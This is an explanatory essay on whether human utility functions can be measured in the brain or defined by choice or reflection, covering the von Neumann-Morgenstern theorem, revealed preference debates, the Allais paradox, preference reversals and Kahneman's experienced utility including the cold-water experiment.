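# Human utility functions: measurable in the brain, or defined only by ideal reflection?

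## What a utility function is and what finding one would require

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that fits a person's preferences. She prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and she prefers gambles with higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to describe what consumers and investors choose, philosophers use them to state what a rational person ought to choose, and some neuroscientists look for something like them in neural activity. People also use the term more loosely for the amount of pleasure someone gets, what she would want if she made no mistakes, or what she would want after thinking everything through. These share a piece of mathematics from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and wants should combine in choice, but a method that finds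 one of them may be useless for finding another.

### From a ranking to a scale

Suppose a woman has a free week and can spend it working, by a lake or in the mountains. She likes the mountains best and work least. Any three numbers that increase from work to the lake to the mountains describe that ranking, such as 1, 2 and 3 or −8, 0 and 100. Utility that represents only a ranking is called ordinal, and having an ordinal utility function requires little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that one exists for a finite set of options if and only if the person can compare every pair of them and her comparisons never run in a circle.

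Ordinal utility is not enough to guide choices when outcomes depend on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry on expected utility, gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet scores 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking dry with free hands 10, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same outcomes score 2, 4 and 8, their order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Choosing between gambles therefore requires cardinal utility, which also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

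Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" thought nothing could provide such information. Someone who picks tea over coffee, and coffee over milk, has shown only an order of preference. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the solution to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than choices between sure things. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944 with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

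For the woman with the free week, their method sets the utility of work, her worst outcome, at 0 and that of the mountains, her best, at 1. To find the utility of the lake, we offer her a choice between the lake for certain and a gamble that gives her the mountains with some probability and work otherwise. She takes the lake when the chance of the mountains is 30% and the gamble when it is 90%. If she is indifferent at 60%, the lake has the same utility as the gamble, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If she were indifferent at 95% instead, the lake's utility would be 0.95, nearly as high as that of the mountains.

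The same method works for outcomes better or worse than both end points. If she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of a month in Japan and a 50% chance of work, then half of Japan's utility equals 1, so Japan's utility is 2. She prefers work to a week in hospital. If she is indifferent between work for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the mountains and a 20% chance of hospital, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × h = 0, so hospital's utility, h, is −4.

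### The axioms and the theorem

The arithmetic assumes that she ranks gambles by their expected utility, which looks circular. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as applying the rule backwards, reasoning from choices to wants instead of from wants to choices. Any measurement of something unseen relies on an assumption like this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated four axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the assumption to hold.

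Completeness means that for any two options, including gambles, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds the mountains at least as good as the lake, and the lake at least as good as work, she finds the mountains at least as good as work. Continuity means that when she ranks one option between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to her as the middle option, just as the 60% gamble was exactly as good as the lake. Independence means that mixing the same third prize, at the same probability, into two options does not change which one she prefers. If she prefers the lake to work, she also prefers a coin toss between the lake and Japan to a coin toss between work and Japan.

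None of the four axioms is beyond dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory notes that completeness holds automatically if a preference is just what a person would pick, since she has to pick something. If a preference is a judgement, she may have none, for example between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who would swap A for B and B for C, but would then pay to swap C for A, ends up with what she started with, but poorer. Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Many people say that death is such an outcome when the prize is $10, but would still cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence seems compelling in the abstract, but it is the axiom that experimental subjects are best known for violating.

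A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* such that she always ranks gambles by their expected *u*. Any two such functions differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit.

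The example shows the idea of the proof. By continuity, each outcome has a matching gamble between the worst and the best. By independence, the outcome can be swapped for its match inside any larger gamble. If a coin toss decides between the lake and the mountains, replacing the lake with its 60% gamble gives the woman a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 chance of the mountains and a 0.2 chance of work. (This assumes that she treats a gamble within a gamble as the single gamble with the same overall odds.) Every gamble on the three outcomes reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome. She prefers the gamble with the larger chance, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

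### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

No choice the woman could make would distinguish *u* from *a·u + b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. Because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, the gamble's new expected utility is *a* times the old one plus *b*. If one gamble had a higher expected utility than another before, it still does. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, work moves from 0 to 1, the lake from 0.6 to 3.4 and the mountains from 1 to 5. The 60% gamble is now worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is still the same as the lake.

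Temperature scales work the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 on the Fahrenheit scale. Likewise, Japan has twice the utility of the mountains on the first scale (2 against 1) but less than twice on the second (9 against 5). The ratio between gaps stays the same under every permitted rescaling. The step from work to the lake is one and a half times the step from the lake to the mountains on both the first scale (0.6 against 0.4) and the second (2.4 against 1.6).

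This limits what "measuring" a utility function can mean. Saying that an outcome has utility 5 is uninformative until someone has fixed the utilities of two reference outcomes. An instrument that measured utility would have to reproduce the ratios between differences in utility. If its readings put outcomes in the right order but spaced them wrongly, they would be only ordinal. The instrument's zero, such as a silent neuron, would not mark a natural zero of utility unless a further argument showed that it did.

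The comparison with heat has also been a reason for optimism. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern answered critics who thought economic quantities too vague for mathematics. They pointed out that precise measurements of heat came after the mathematical theory of heat, and because of it. Before that theory, they wrote, the prospects for measuring heat were worse than the prospects for economic measurement in their own day. But thermometer readings turned out to track the energy of moving molecules, which has a natural zero. The axioms cannot establish whether numbers derived from gambles track anything comparable inside a person.

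### Utility in decision theory and utility in ethics

The classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used "utility" in an older sense, to mean pleasure or happiness. Utilitarian ethics needs roughly this kind of quantity, which measures how good a life or an outcome is and can be added up across people. The utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem measures preference, whatever the preference is for. For a father who would die to save his child, an outcome in which he feels nothing has high utility. The mathematics does not require interpreting utility as preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility points out. The philosopher John Broome interprets the numbers as measuring which outcomes are objectively better, but this requires a claim about goodness that the mathematics does not contain.

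Adding utilities across people fails for a related reason. Each person's utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and people's choices don't determine how to convert one person's scale into another's. Suppose two people both rank the mountains above the lake and the lake above work, and both treat the lake as equal to the 60% gamble. Their utility functions can be identical even if one of them loves the mountains and the other only finds them the least bad option.

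*Expected utility* (2002) reports that Leonard Savage, who extended the theorem to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, warned at the time against confusing the new function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty meaningless. According to the encyclopedia article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, the function is cardinal only in relation to the probabilities in the lotteries. On that view, the 0.6 in the example describes which gambles the woman would accept. Reading it as "the lake would give her 60% of the satisfaction" adds a psychological claim that the procedure gave no evidence for.

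### Whether anything in the head corresponds to the numbers

The theorem proves that a description exists, not that the woman, or any part of her brain, calculates expected utilities or stores the number 0.6. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational people "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and they need not even have the concept. On the as-if view, a utility function only describes choices and need not correspond to anything in the head. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, attributes a view of this kind to several mid-century theorists, including Arrow, and to many contemporary economists. It contrasts them with psychological realists such as Maurice Allais, for whom the function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire.

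Getting from the theorem to realism requires an extra premise, which the entry on expected utility calls the Reality Condition: if a person can be represented as having a certain utility function, she really has it. Several philosophers have objected that the same preferences can always be represented in other ways. For example, let *v* be 10 raised to the power *u*, so that work gets 1, the lake about 4 and the mountains 10. Score a gamble by raising each outcome's *v* to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The 60% gamble scores 10 to the power 0.6, about 4, which is level with the lake, and the two scoring rules also agree about every other gamble. The woman's choices therefore could not show whether she averages *u* or multiplies powers of *v*. Yet *v* puts the lake only a third of the way from work to the mountains, while *u* puts it 60% of the way. The theorem's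 uniqueness result holds only for someone who has already decided to score gambles by averages.

A realist can reply that further facts pick out the right representation, but must then say what those facts are. Brain activity and introspection are obvious candidates. Whether either could count as evidence depends on how a person's preferences relate to her utility function, which is disputed. Constructivists hold that her preferences define the function, so nothing else bears on what it is, and a brain scan could at best help to predict the preferences. Their opponents hold that preferences are one source of evidence among several about a quantity that exists independently of them, so a scan could correct what her choices seem to show.

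### Four questions for any account

Every account of a person's utility function has to answer four questions. Does it exist in actual people? Is it unique, or do several functions fit equally well? How could anyone observe it? And what authority does it have over what she, or others acting for her, should do?

The utility function in the theorem exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, though the theorem does not establish whether any living person's do. Given the rule of averaging, the function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. In principle, it can be worked out from a person's choices between gambles, but a full set would require far more choices than anyone makes in a lifetime. The theorem does not address what authority the function has. A man determined to ruin a rival, whatever the harm to himself, can satisfy all four axioms, and his utility function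 is then as well defined as a generous person's. If the axioms are requirements of reason, he has grounds to keep his preferences consistent, but this does not give anyone else a reason to help him satisfy them.

The brain-measurement and ideal-reflection answers came to be opposed because they started from different gaps in this account. Neuroscientists recorded neurons that fire faster for options an animal values more, and could reply to the as-if view that utility might be a real quantity in the brain, which an electrode or a scanner could measure. Moral philosophers were more concerned with whether a person's actual wants should count, since people want things out of ignorance, habit or confusion. It seemed to many of them that what should count is what a person would want with better information and in reflective equilibrium, the state she reaches by revising her judgements and principles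 until they fit together. The first answer makes a person's utility function a fact about her current brain, possibly including its mistakes, while the second makes it a fact about how she would turn out under conditions she may never meet. On the second answer, a recording of her neurons today is at most a starting point for working out her utility function.

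## Utility as a summary of a person's choices

On the least demanding account, a person's utility function is only a summary of her choices. This account requires that a utility function be about choices alone and that people choose consistently enough to have one.

### Reading preferences off purchases

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild consumer theory from purchases, without mentioning unobservable satisfactions. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson required that she never reveal the opposite preference on another day.

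Suppose bread costs $2 a loaf and fruit $1 a bag, and a shopper spends $12 on five loaves and two bags. She could have bought two loaves and six bags for $10. The next week bread costs $1 and fruit $2, and she spends $14 on two loaves and six bags, when five loaves and two bags would have cost $9. Each week she turned down the other week's basket although it was cheaper. If she always prefers more to less, no utility function fits her choices, because each basket would need a higher number than the other.

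In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the requirement to chains of purchases, so that a shopper who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C never reveals one for C over A. He proved that a consumer who meets the extended requirement behaves as a utility maximiser would. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Samuelson had hoped to do without utility, but his successors used his idea to derive utility functions from purchases, although these functions are only ordinal.

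To combine two weeks of a person's shopping, we also have to assume that her tastes stayed the same. The economist Bernheim (2008) pointed out in *Neuroeconomics* that we only ever see one choice by one person at one moment, never everything she would have chosen from every possible menu. A lecture published by the IFS, a British research institute, describes tests that also show how tastes have changed when a single utility function does not fit.

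Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of leaving the mind out of theories of choice. In a 1953 essay, he considered an expert billiards player. We can predict the player's shots well by supposing that he knows the equations for the paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly and calculates instantly. Nobody thinks he does any of this, but he would not be an expert unless his shots usually came out as if he did. Friedman argued that a theory of consumers should likewise be judged by its predictions.

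The comparison is of limited help because a consumer's choices have no independent standard to approximate. Physics determines which shot will sink the ball, whatever the player does, but the economist works out the consumer's utility function from her choices. An as-if theory may also fail when circumstances change. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who accepts models that leave out the real process when the aim is to predict a fixed and limited range of behaviour. For situations nobody has yet studied, he prefers models whose parts correspond to something psychological.

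### The argument for mindless economics

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer stated this view in its most uncompromising form in "The Case for Mindless Economics", an essay they circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. They were answering neuroeconomists, who measure brain activity while people make decisions and had argued that economics needed their results.

Gul and Pesendorfer start from the premise that choice defines utility. Saying that the lake has more utility for someone than work means that she would choose it over work. They add that economic theories concern only choice, so two theories that predict the same choices in every situation are the same theory. An observation can count for or against a theory only if it bears on something the theory implies. A theory of utility implies nothing about neurons, so brain data can neither confirm nor refute it.

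The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to defining utility by choice because choices also depend on beliefs. He gives the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo could have lived with Juliet but chose death, even though he did not prefer death to life with her. Anyone who inferred that preference from his choice would expect him to drink the poison even if he knew she was alive. For Hausman, a preference is a person's overall comparison of two options, and it leads to a choice only in combination with the person's beliefs.

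Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about beliefs but denies that it refutes the theory. She argues that economists need beliefs only to describe the options. Romeo, for example, believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet. Thoma wants the description of each option to fit the person's beliefs and to include any feature that would change the person's choice if they thought it present or absent. Economists who describe options this way can keep using "preference" to mean a pattern of choice and stay neutral about the psychology behind it.

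Critics suspect that Thoma's test reintroduces psychology under another name. The description should include Juliet's death but not the colour of the tomb, and the obvious reason is that Romeo cares about Juliet and not about the colour. Thoma can reply that her test is still behavioural, because it depends only on whether his choice would change. But an economist running the test has to know what Romeo believes, and some of the best evidence about that is what he says. Her defence still defines preference as a pattern in choice, but it admits evidence that Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to exclude.

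Another complaint is that if preferences just are choices, they cannot explain choices. "She went to the mountains because she preferred them" would mean that she went because she went. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that a single utility function can explain many of someone's choices by bringing them under one pattern, even if it doesn't identify their cause. The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks that both camps have misdescribed what economists do. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can be produced by different mechanisms, much as glass and dry biscuit are brittle for different reasons. On his view, a neuroscientist could study the mechanism in a particular person without finding what preferences are in general.

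### Whether theories of choice are only about choice

Even if choices were the only evidence economists could ever have, their theories could still be about more than choices. Dietrich and List observe that archaeologists use the pots and pans they dig up to develop theories about how people lived. Physicists infer that electrons exist from the trails they leave in a cloud chamber.

Dietrich and List use the same reasoning to defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind. The best theories of decision refer to preferences and beliefs. Researchers in other sciences accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, unless they have special reasons to doubt those theories. If economics is a normal science, economists should do the same. The exception for doubtful theories matters more than Dietrich and List allow, since experiments have given economists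 many reasons to doubt that expected utility describes how people choose.

Their best illustration comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. If the large apple has already gone, she takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size yields both choices. She may be following a rule against taking the biggest, or she may want her host's approval, and both explanations fit everything she does at the table. Dietrich and List think that one explanation can still be true and that asking her could help settle which. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the two explanations would lead to different choices somewhere, perhaps when the host leaves the room. That is often true, but an economist would have to guess what the guest is thinking to know to test her choices there.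 *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because it includes content that no choice procedure could reveal.

Mentalism gives little support to the idea that utility can be measured in the brain. For Dietrich and List, a preference is whatever state directs a person's actions, and it need not be a stored number. They also doubt that neuroscience could replace explanations in terms of wants. A cat's owner can predict that it will come to the kitchen because she knows it wants food and thinks there is some there. If the smell of food moves to the living room, she changes her prediction at once, but nobody could rework an account of the cat's individual neurons to do the same. Dietrich and List conclude that Gul and Pesendorfer have mistaken a case for leaving the brain out of economics, a "brainless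 economics", for a case for leaving out the mind.

### What brain data could show

Bernheim takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that preferences and utilities are "merely constructs" with which economists summarise behaviour, and he gives an example of how looking for them inside a decision maker can mislead. A computer stores the winner of every possible pair of options, such as the mountains over the lake and the lake over work. Given a menu, it provisionally chooses the first item, looks up the winner between it and the next item, keeps that winner and repeats this to the end of the menu. If the stored winners never form a cycle, it chooses exactly as a utility maximiser would, even though its code contains no utilities and no ranked list. A researcher who found no utilities in the code and concluded that the computer did not choose like a utility maximiser would be wrong.

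Evidence that something in the brain tracks expected payoffs would also not show that a person's choices obey the axioms. A program, for example, could calculate expected payoffs and then have another routine override them.

Bernheim still thinks brain data could matter. A person's choices can satisfy an axiom only if her brain can produce such choices. If neuroscientists knew her whole decision procedure, they could work out whether it obeys the axiom. Without that knowledge, they would have to identify every procedure that yields choices consistent with the axiom, then the neural processes that could carry out each one, and then some measurable feature that distinguishes those processes from all others. In 2008 Bernheim knew of nobody who had done this for any widely used axiom.

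He thought it more promising to start from a specific theory of the brain. Suppose the brain assigns a value to each object on a menu, and people take the object with the highest value. Researchers could measure these values while someone looks at the full menu, then let her choose from parts of it. If the theory is right and her choices are consistent, she should always take the available object with the highest measured value. The result would be evidence about the axiom, but only as reliable as the assumed theory of the brain.

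Much of Bernheim's remaining scepticism concerns whether brain data are useful to economists. He imagines a graduate student who can predict almost perfectly which customers will buy milk, by checking whether they reach for a carton. Economists would have no use for this prediction, because they want to know how prices and taxes affect purchases, and many brain signals come just as late in the process. The complaint is fair, but whether people have utility functions does not depend on what economists find useful. In 2008 it was reasonable to conclude that brain data had not tested the theory, but Gul and Pesendorfer did not establish the premises needed to show that brain data cannot test it.

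### Choices that no expected utility fits

People's choices, the evidence Gul and Pesendorfer themselves rely on, create a more immediate difficulty. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices between gambles, which most textbooks now state in dollars. Each gamble can be pictured as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
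|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they would rather have a certain $1 million than run even a 1% risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people choose D over C because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

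No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility. Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires

*u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and taking 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1) + 0.89 *u*(0),

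and taking 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so it doesn't matter how cautious the person is or how little she would care about a fifth million. In the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. The independence axiom requires her to ignore the tickets that pay the same within each pair, so she must choose either A and C or B and D.

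Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, at first made the forbidden pair of choices himself. After setting the problem out by tickets, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer. Other people look at the same table and stand by their choices. Some say that drawing ticket 1 under B would be worse than drawing it under D, because under B they would have given up a guaranteed million. If "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed million" is a separate outcome with its own utility, the contradiction disappears. Thoma's rule for describing options seems to permit this, since having turned down the million affects what people choose. But if economists may add an outcome whenever choices do not fit the theory, they can make almost any set of choices fit, and saying that someone maximises expected utility then means very little.

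Allais's result is compatible with ordinal utility, since someone who chooses A and D may still rank all gambles consistently. But it means that a researcher who uses gambles to place the lake at 0.6 might have gotten a different number with different gambles.

### Prices, choices and a circle

A second group of experiments also casts doubt on the ranking. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of bets with similar expected winnings. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other offered a low chance of a large one. For example, the first bet might have a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lose $1, while the second might have an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lose $1.50. On average, these bets pay $3.86 and $3.85.

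In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. People often chose the safer bet but asked more for the riskier one. For 127 of the students, this happened every time they had chosen the safer bet, while the opposite reversal was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from careless experiments or weak incentives. They ran their own version in 1979 with real payments, and the effect persisted.

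Suppose that a student chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $6. Judging by her prices, she would rather have the riskier bet than $5, and $5 rather than the safer bet. Judging by her choice, she would rather have the safer bet than the riskier one. If a utility function represented all three preferences, then

*u*(riskier) > *u*($5) > *u*(safer) > *u*(riskier),

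and the riskier bet's utility would have to be greater than itself. No rescaling or clever way of handling probabilities can help, because a circle has no top and bottom to which larger and smaller numbers could correspond.

However, the circle mixes two ways of asking, having people choose between bets and having them price each one. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) tested whether the reversals arise because people's choices run in circles or because of the pricing. They traced most reversals to the pricing, particularly to people asking too much for bets with large prizes. This is probably because someone naming a price starts from the sum she could win and does not adjust it far enough for the odds. If so, her choices can still be consistent with one another. But one utility function may fit her choices and a different one her prices,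 and we cannot tell from her behaviour which is hers.

### Preferences made at the moment of asking

Slovic and others argued more broadly from such results that for many things, people have no existing ranking. They construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, and a different question brings different considerations. This is most plausible for unfamiliar judgments, such as how much money would compensate someone for the loss of a distant wetland, and much less plausible for a choice between tea and coffee by someone who has drunk both every day for years. Where this is true, an economist who asks people questions to measure their utility functions partly creates the preferences she measures.

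Defenders of utility reply that a person with stable preferences may still choose inconsistently, particularly when two options are nearly equal, because they misread a label or lose concentration. Such mistakes cannot by themselves explain why Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals ran so heavily in one direction. But they might well explain much of the inconsistency in ordinary choices, which economists can measure.

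Afriat's measure is the share of a person's budget that we can count before her purchases contradict one another. In the first week the shopper spent $12 and turned down a basket that cost $10. If we count less than 10/12 of what she spent, the $10 basket no longer counts as affordable, and the contradiction disappears. Her score is therefore about 0.83, compared with 1 for someone whose purchases fit a utility function exactly.

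In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues measured this score for 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The exchange rate between the accounts changed with each decision. The average score was 0.88, well above that of simulated people who chose at random. Scores varied widely, and people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth.

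For most of these people, a single utility function comes close to describing all 25 decisions, so they were clearly not making up a new preference for each question. This is strong evidence against the theory that people construct their preferences whenever they choose. But all the questions took the same form and came in one sitting, and those are the conditions in which even someone who constructs her preferences would be most likely to answer consistently. High scores are also compatible with a brain that works like Bernheim's computer, and with choices that violate the independence axiom. A score also doesn't show where someone went wrong. The shopper's 0.83 means that a utility function nearly fits both of her baskets, but we can't tell from it which basket she would rather have.

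## Utility as measured pleasure and pain

Long before economists inferred utility from choices, some hoped to measure it directly, as pleasure and pain. If utility is how good an experience feels, one of the shopper's two baskets may have been better for her even though her purchases contradict each other, and someone who could measure her feelings would know which.

### Bentham's sum and Edgeworth's machine

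Jeremy Bentham set out a method for measuring pleasure and pain in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Someone judging an act should also consider "fecundity", the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasures, "purity", the chance that pain will not follow it, and "extent", the number of people affected. A legislator adds up the pleasures an act gives one person, subtracts the pains, does the same for everyone else and combines the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought decisions would be more exact the closer people came to doing it.

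In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would measure how much pleasure a person felt from moment to moment and plot it as a curve. The person's happiness over a period would be the area between the curve and the zero line, ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*, where *u*(*t*) is the pleasure at time *t*. Time spent in pain would count as negative area. A concert that gives someone 3 units of pleasure for forty minutes and 6 units for the last twenty would score 3 × 40 + 6 × 20 = 240.

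The curve shows only intensity and duration. Certainty and nearness affect how much a future pleasure counts in a decision, but not how it feels when it arrives. Edgeworth's proposed unit was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. He treated all such increases as equal, whoever felt them, but admitted he could not prove they were.

### Why economists gave it up

Edgeworth expected advances in "physio-psychology" to make it possible to measure utility directly (Colander 2007, *Retrospectives*), but no instrument for doing so arrived. The economists Irving Fisher and Ragnar Frisch took a behaviourist approach instead (Dimand 2023, *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*). They tried to estimate how much people value an extra unit of income, partly to find a principle for just taxation. Meanwhile, Pareto and his successors found that they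 could explain what consumers buy using only a ranking of their preferences, so economists did not need a quantity of pleasure that nobody knew how to observe.

A separate argument concerned comparisons between people. Many utilitarians supported taxing the rich to help the poor because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that how each person values her own money doesn't settle how its value compares between people. Even if each person's hundredth pound matters less to her than her tenth, a rich man's hundredth pound may not matter less to him than a poor man's tenth does to the poor man. Showing that it does would require comparing the two men's satisfactions, which Robbins thought no observation could do. He regarded the case for redistribution as resting on an ethical assumption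 that economics could not supply.

Robbins doubted such comparisons, but an article in Mises Wire points out that he did not call them meaningless, although people often remember him as having done so. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment published in 1938, he traced his doubts to a story about a Brahmin in British India. After hearing an official explain Bentham's principles, the Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this, and in politics he was willing to count people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he could not see what evidence would prove the Brahmin wrong.

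### The return of experienced utility

Psychologists revived the older idea at the end of the twentieth century. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished "decision utility", the weight an outcome gets in a choice, from "experienced utility", how pleasant or unpleasant it is to live through. Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have equal decision utility, but his gasp when shocked shows that their experienced utilities differ.

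Experienced utility itself comes in several forms. Instant utility is how someone feels at a given moment. Remembered utility is her later judgement of the whole episode. Total utility is what that judgement ought to be, given how she felt at each moment, and Kahneman and colleagues state three axioms from which Edgeworth's rule of adding up areas nearly follows:

- Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
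- Making any moment feel better never makes the total worse.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total always raises the total of the whole.

Given a technical continuity assumption, total utility obeys these axioms if and only if it ranks episodes by ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*, where *v* is a function that never decreases and equals 0 for a neutral feeling. *v* is needed because a reading of 8 on a pain meter may not be twice as bad as a reading of 4. If one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4, then *v*(8) is three times *v*(4). A further axiom, which makes differences between readings meaningful, removes the need for *v*, and total utility is then the area under the curve.

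Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, this one has a natural zero. Only its unit is arbitrary, so it makes sense to call one episode twice as bad as another. But a hedonimeter that only ranked moments could not reveal *v*. Somebody would have to judge how much extra time in mild pain is as bad as a short time in severe pain, and the experiments below give reasons to distrust people's judgements about duration.

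Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, draw an explicit parallel with gambles, using lengths of time where von Neumann and Morgenstern used probabilities. Suppose an hour by the lake is as pleasant as 36 minutes in the mountains followed by 24 minutes at work. If we again set work at 0 and the mountains at 1, the lake scores 0.6. This number would describe her pleasure, but her choices between gambles might give a different one.

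The third axiom is the most open to dispute. A walk may be more pleasant than reading a book after a morning at a desk but less pleasant after a morning of tennis, so the parts of a day do not seem to have values of their own. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the axiom concerns feelings, not activities, and that how the walk feels already reflects the effect of the tennis. This answer works only if the momentary readings capture everything that matters. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) expresses doubt that many episodes meet this condition or are fully independent of the other episodes in a life. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also questions the theory's neutrality about time. If order makes no difference, a life that goes from misery to joy is exactly as good as the same moments in reverse, which many people would deny.

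### The cold-water experiment

The best-known evidence that people choose against their own experience is *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). Thirty-two male students put one hand in painfully cold water and then, in a second trial, the other hand. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, but the water then warmed to about 15°C over another 30 seconds. Those extra seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most of the students. Half of the students had the long trial first. They reported their pain throughout by turning a knob, on a scale from 0 to 14. Later they chose which trial to repeat.

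Twenty-two of the 32 students, or 69%, chose the long trial. Among the 21 whose pain had fallen by two points or more during the extra half minute, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the knob, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

Suppose a student's pain stays at 8 for the first minute and then, in the long trial, falls steadily to 4 over another 30 seconds. The short trial contains 8 × 60 = 480 units of pain, and the long one contains 480 + 6 × 30 = 660. But people's memories of such episodes roughly follow the average of the pain at the worst moment and at the end, which is 8 for the short trial and 6 for the long one. Most of the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they said it had caused less discomfort overall. One said afterwards that the choice they had made didn't seem to make much sense.

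The result does not depend on how the pain scale is spaced, since the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more. Nothing the students told the experimenters suggested that they accepted the extra 30 seconds of mild pain in order to have a better memory, though that might have been a sensible reason. They all pulled their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. In unpublished work, people who saw graphs of the two kinds of trial side by side nearly always chose the one with less pain. People's choices depended on how they were asked, as with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets.

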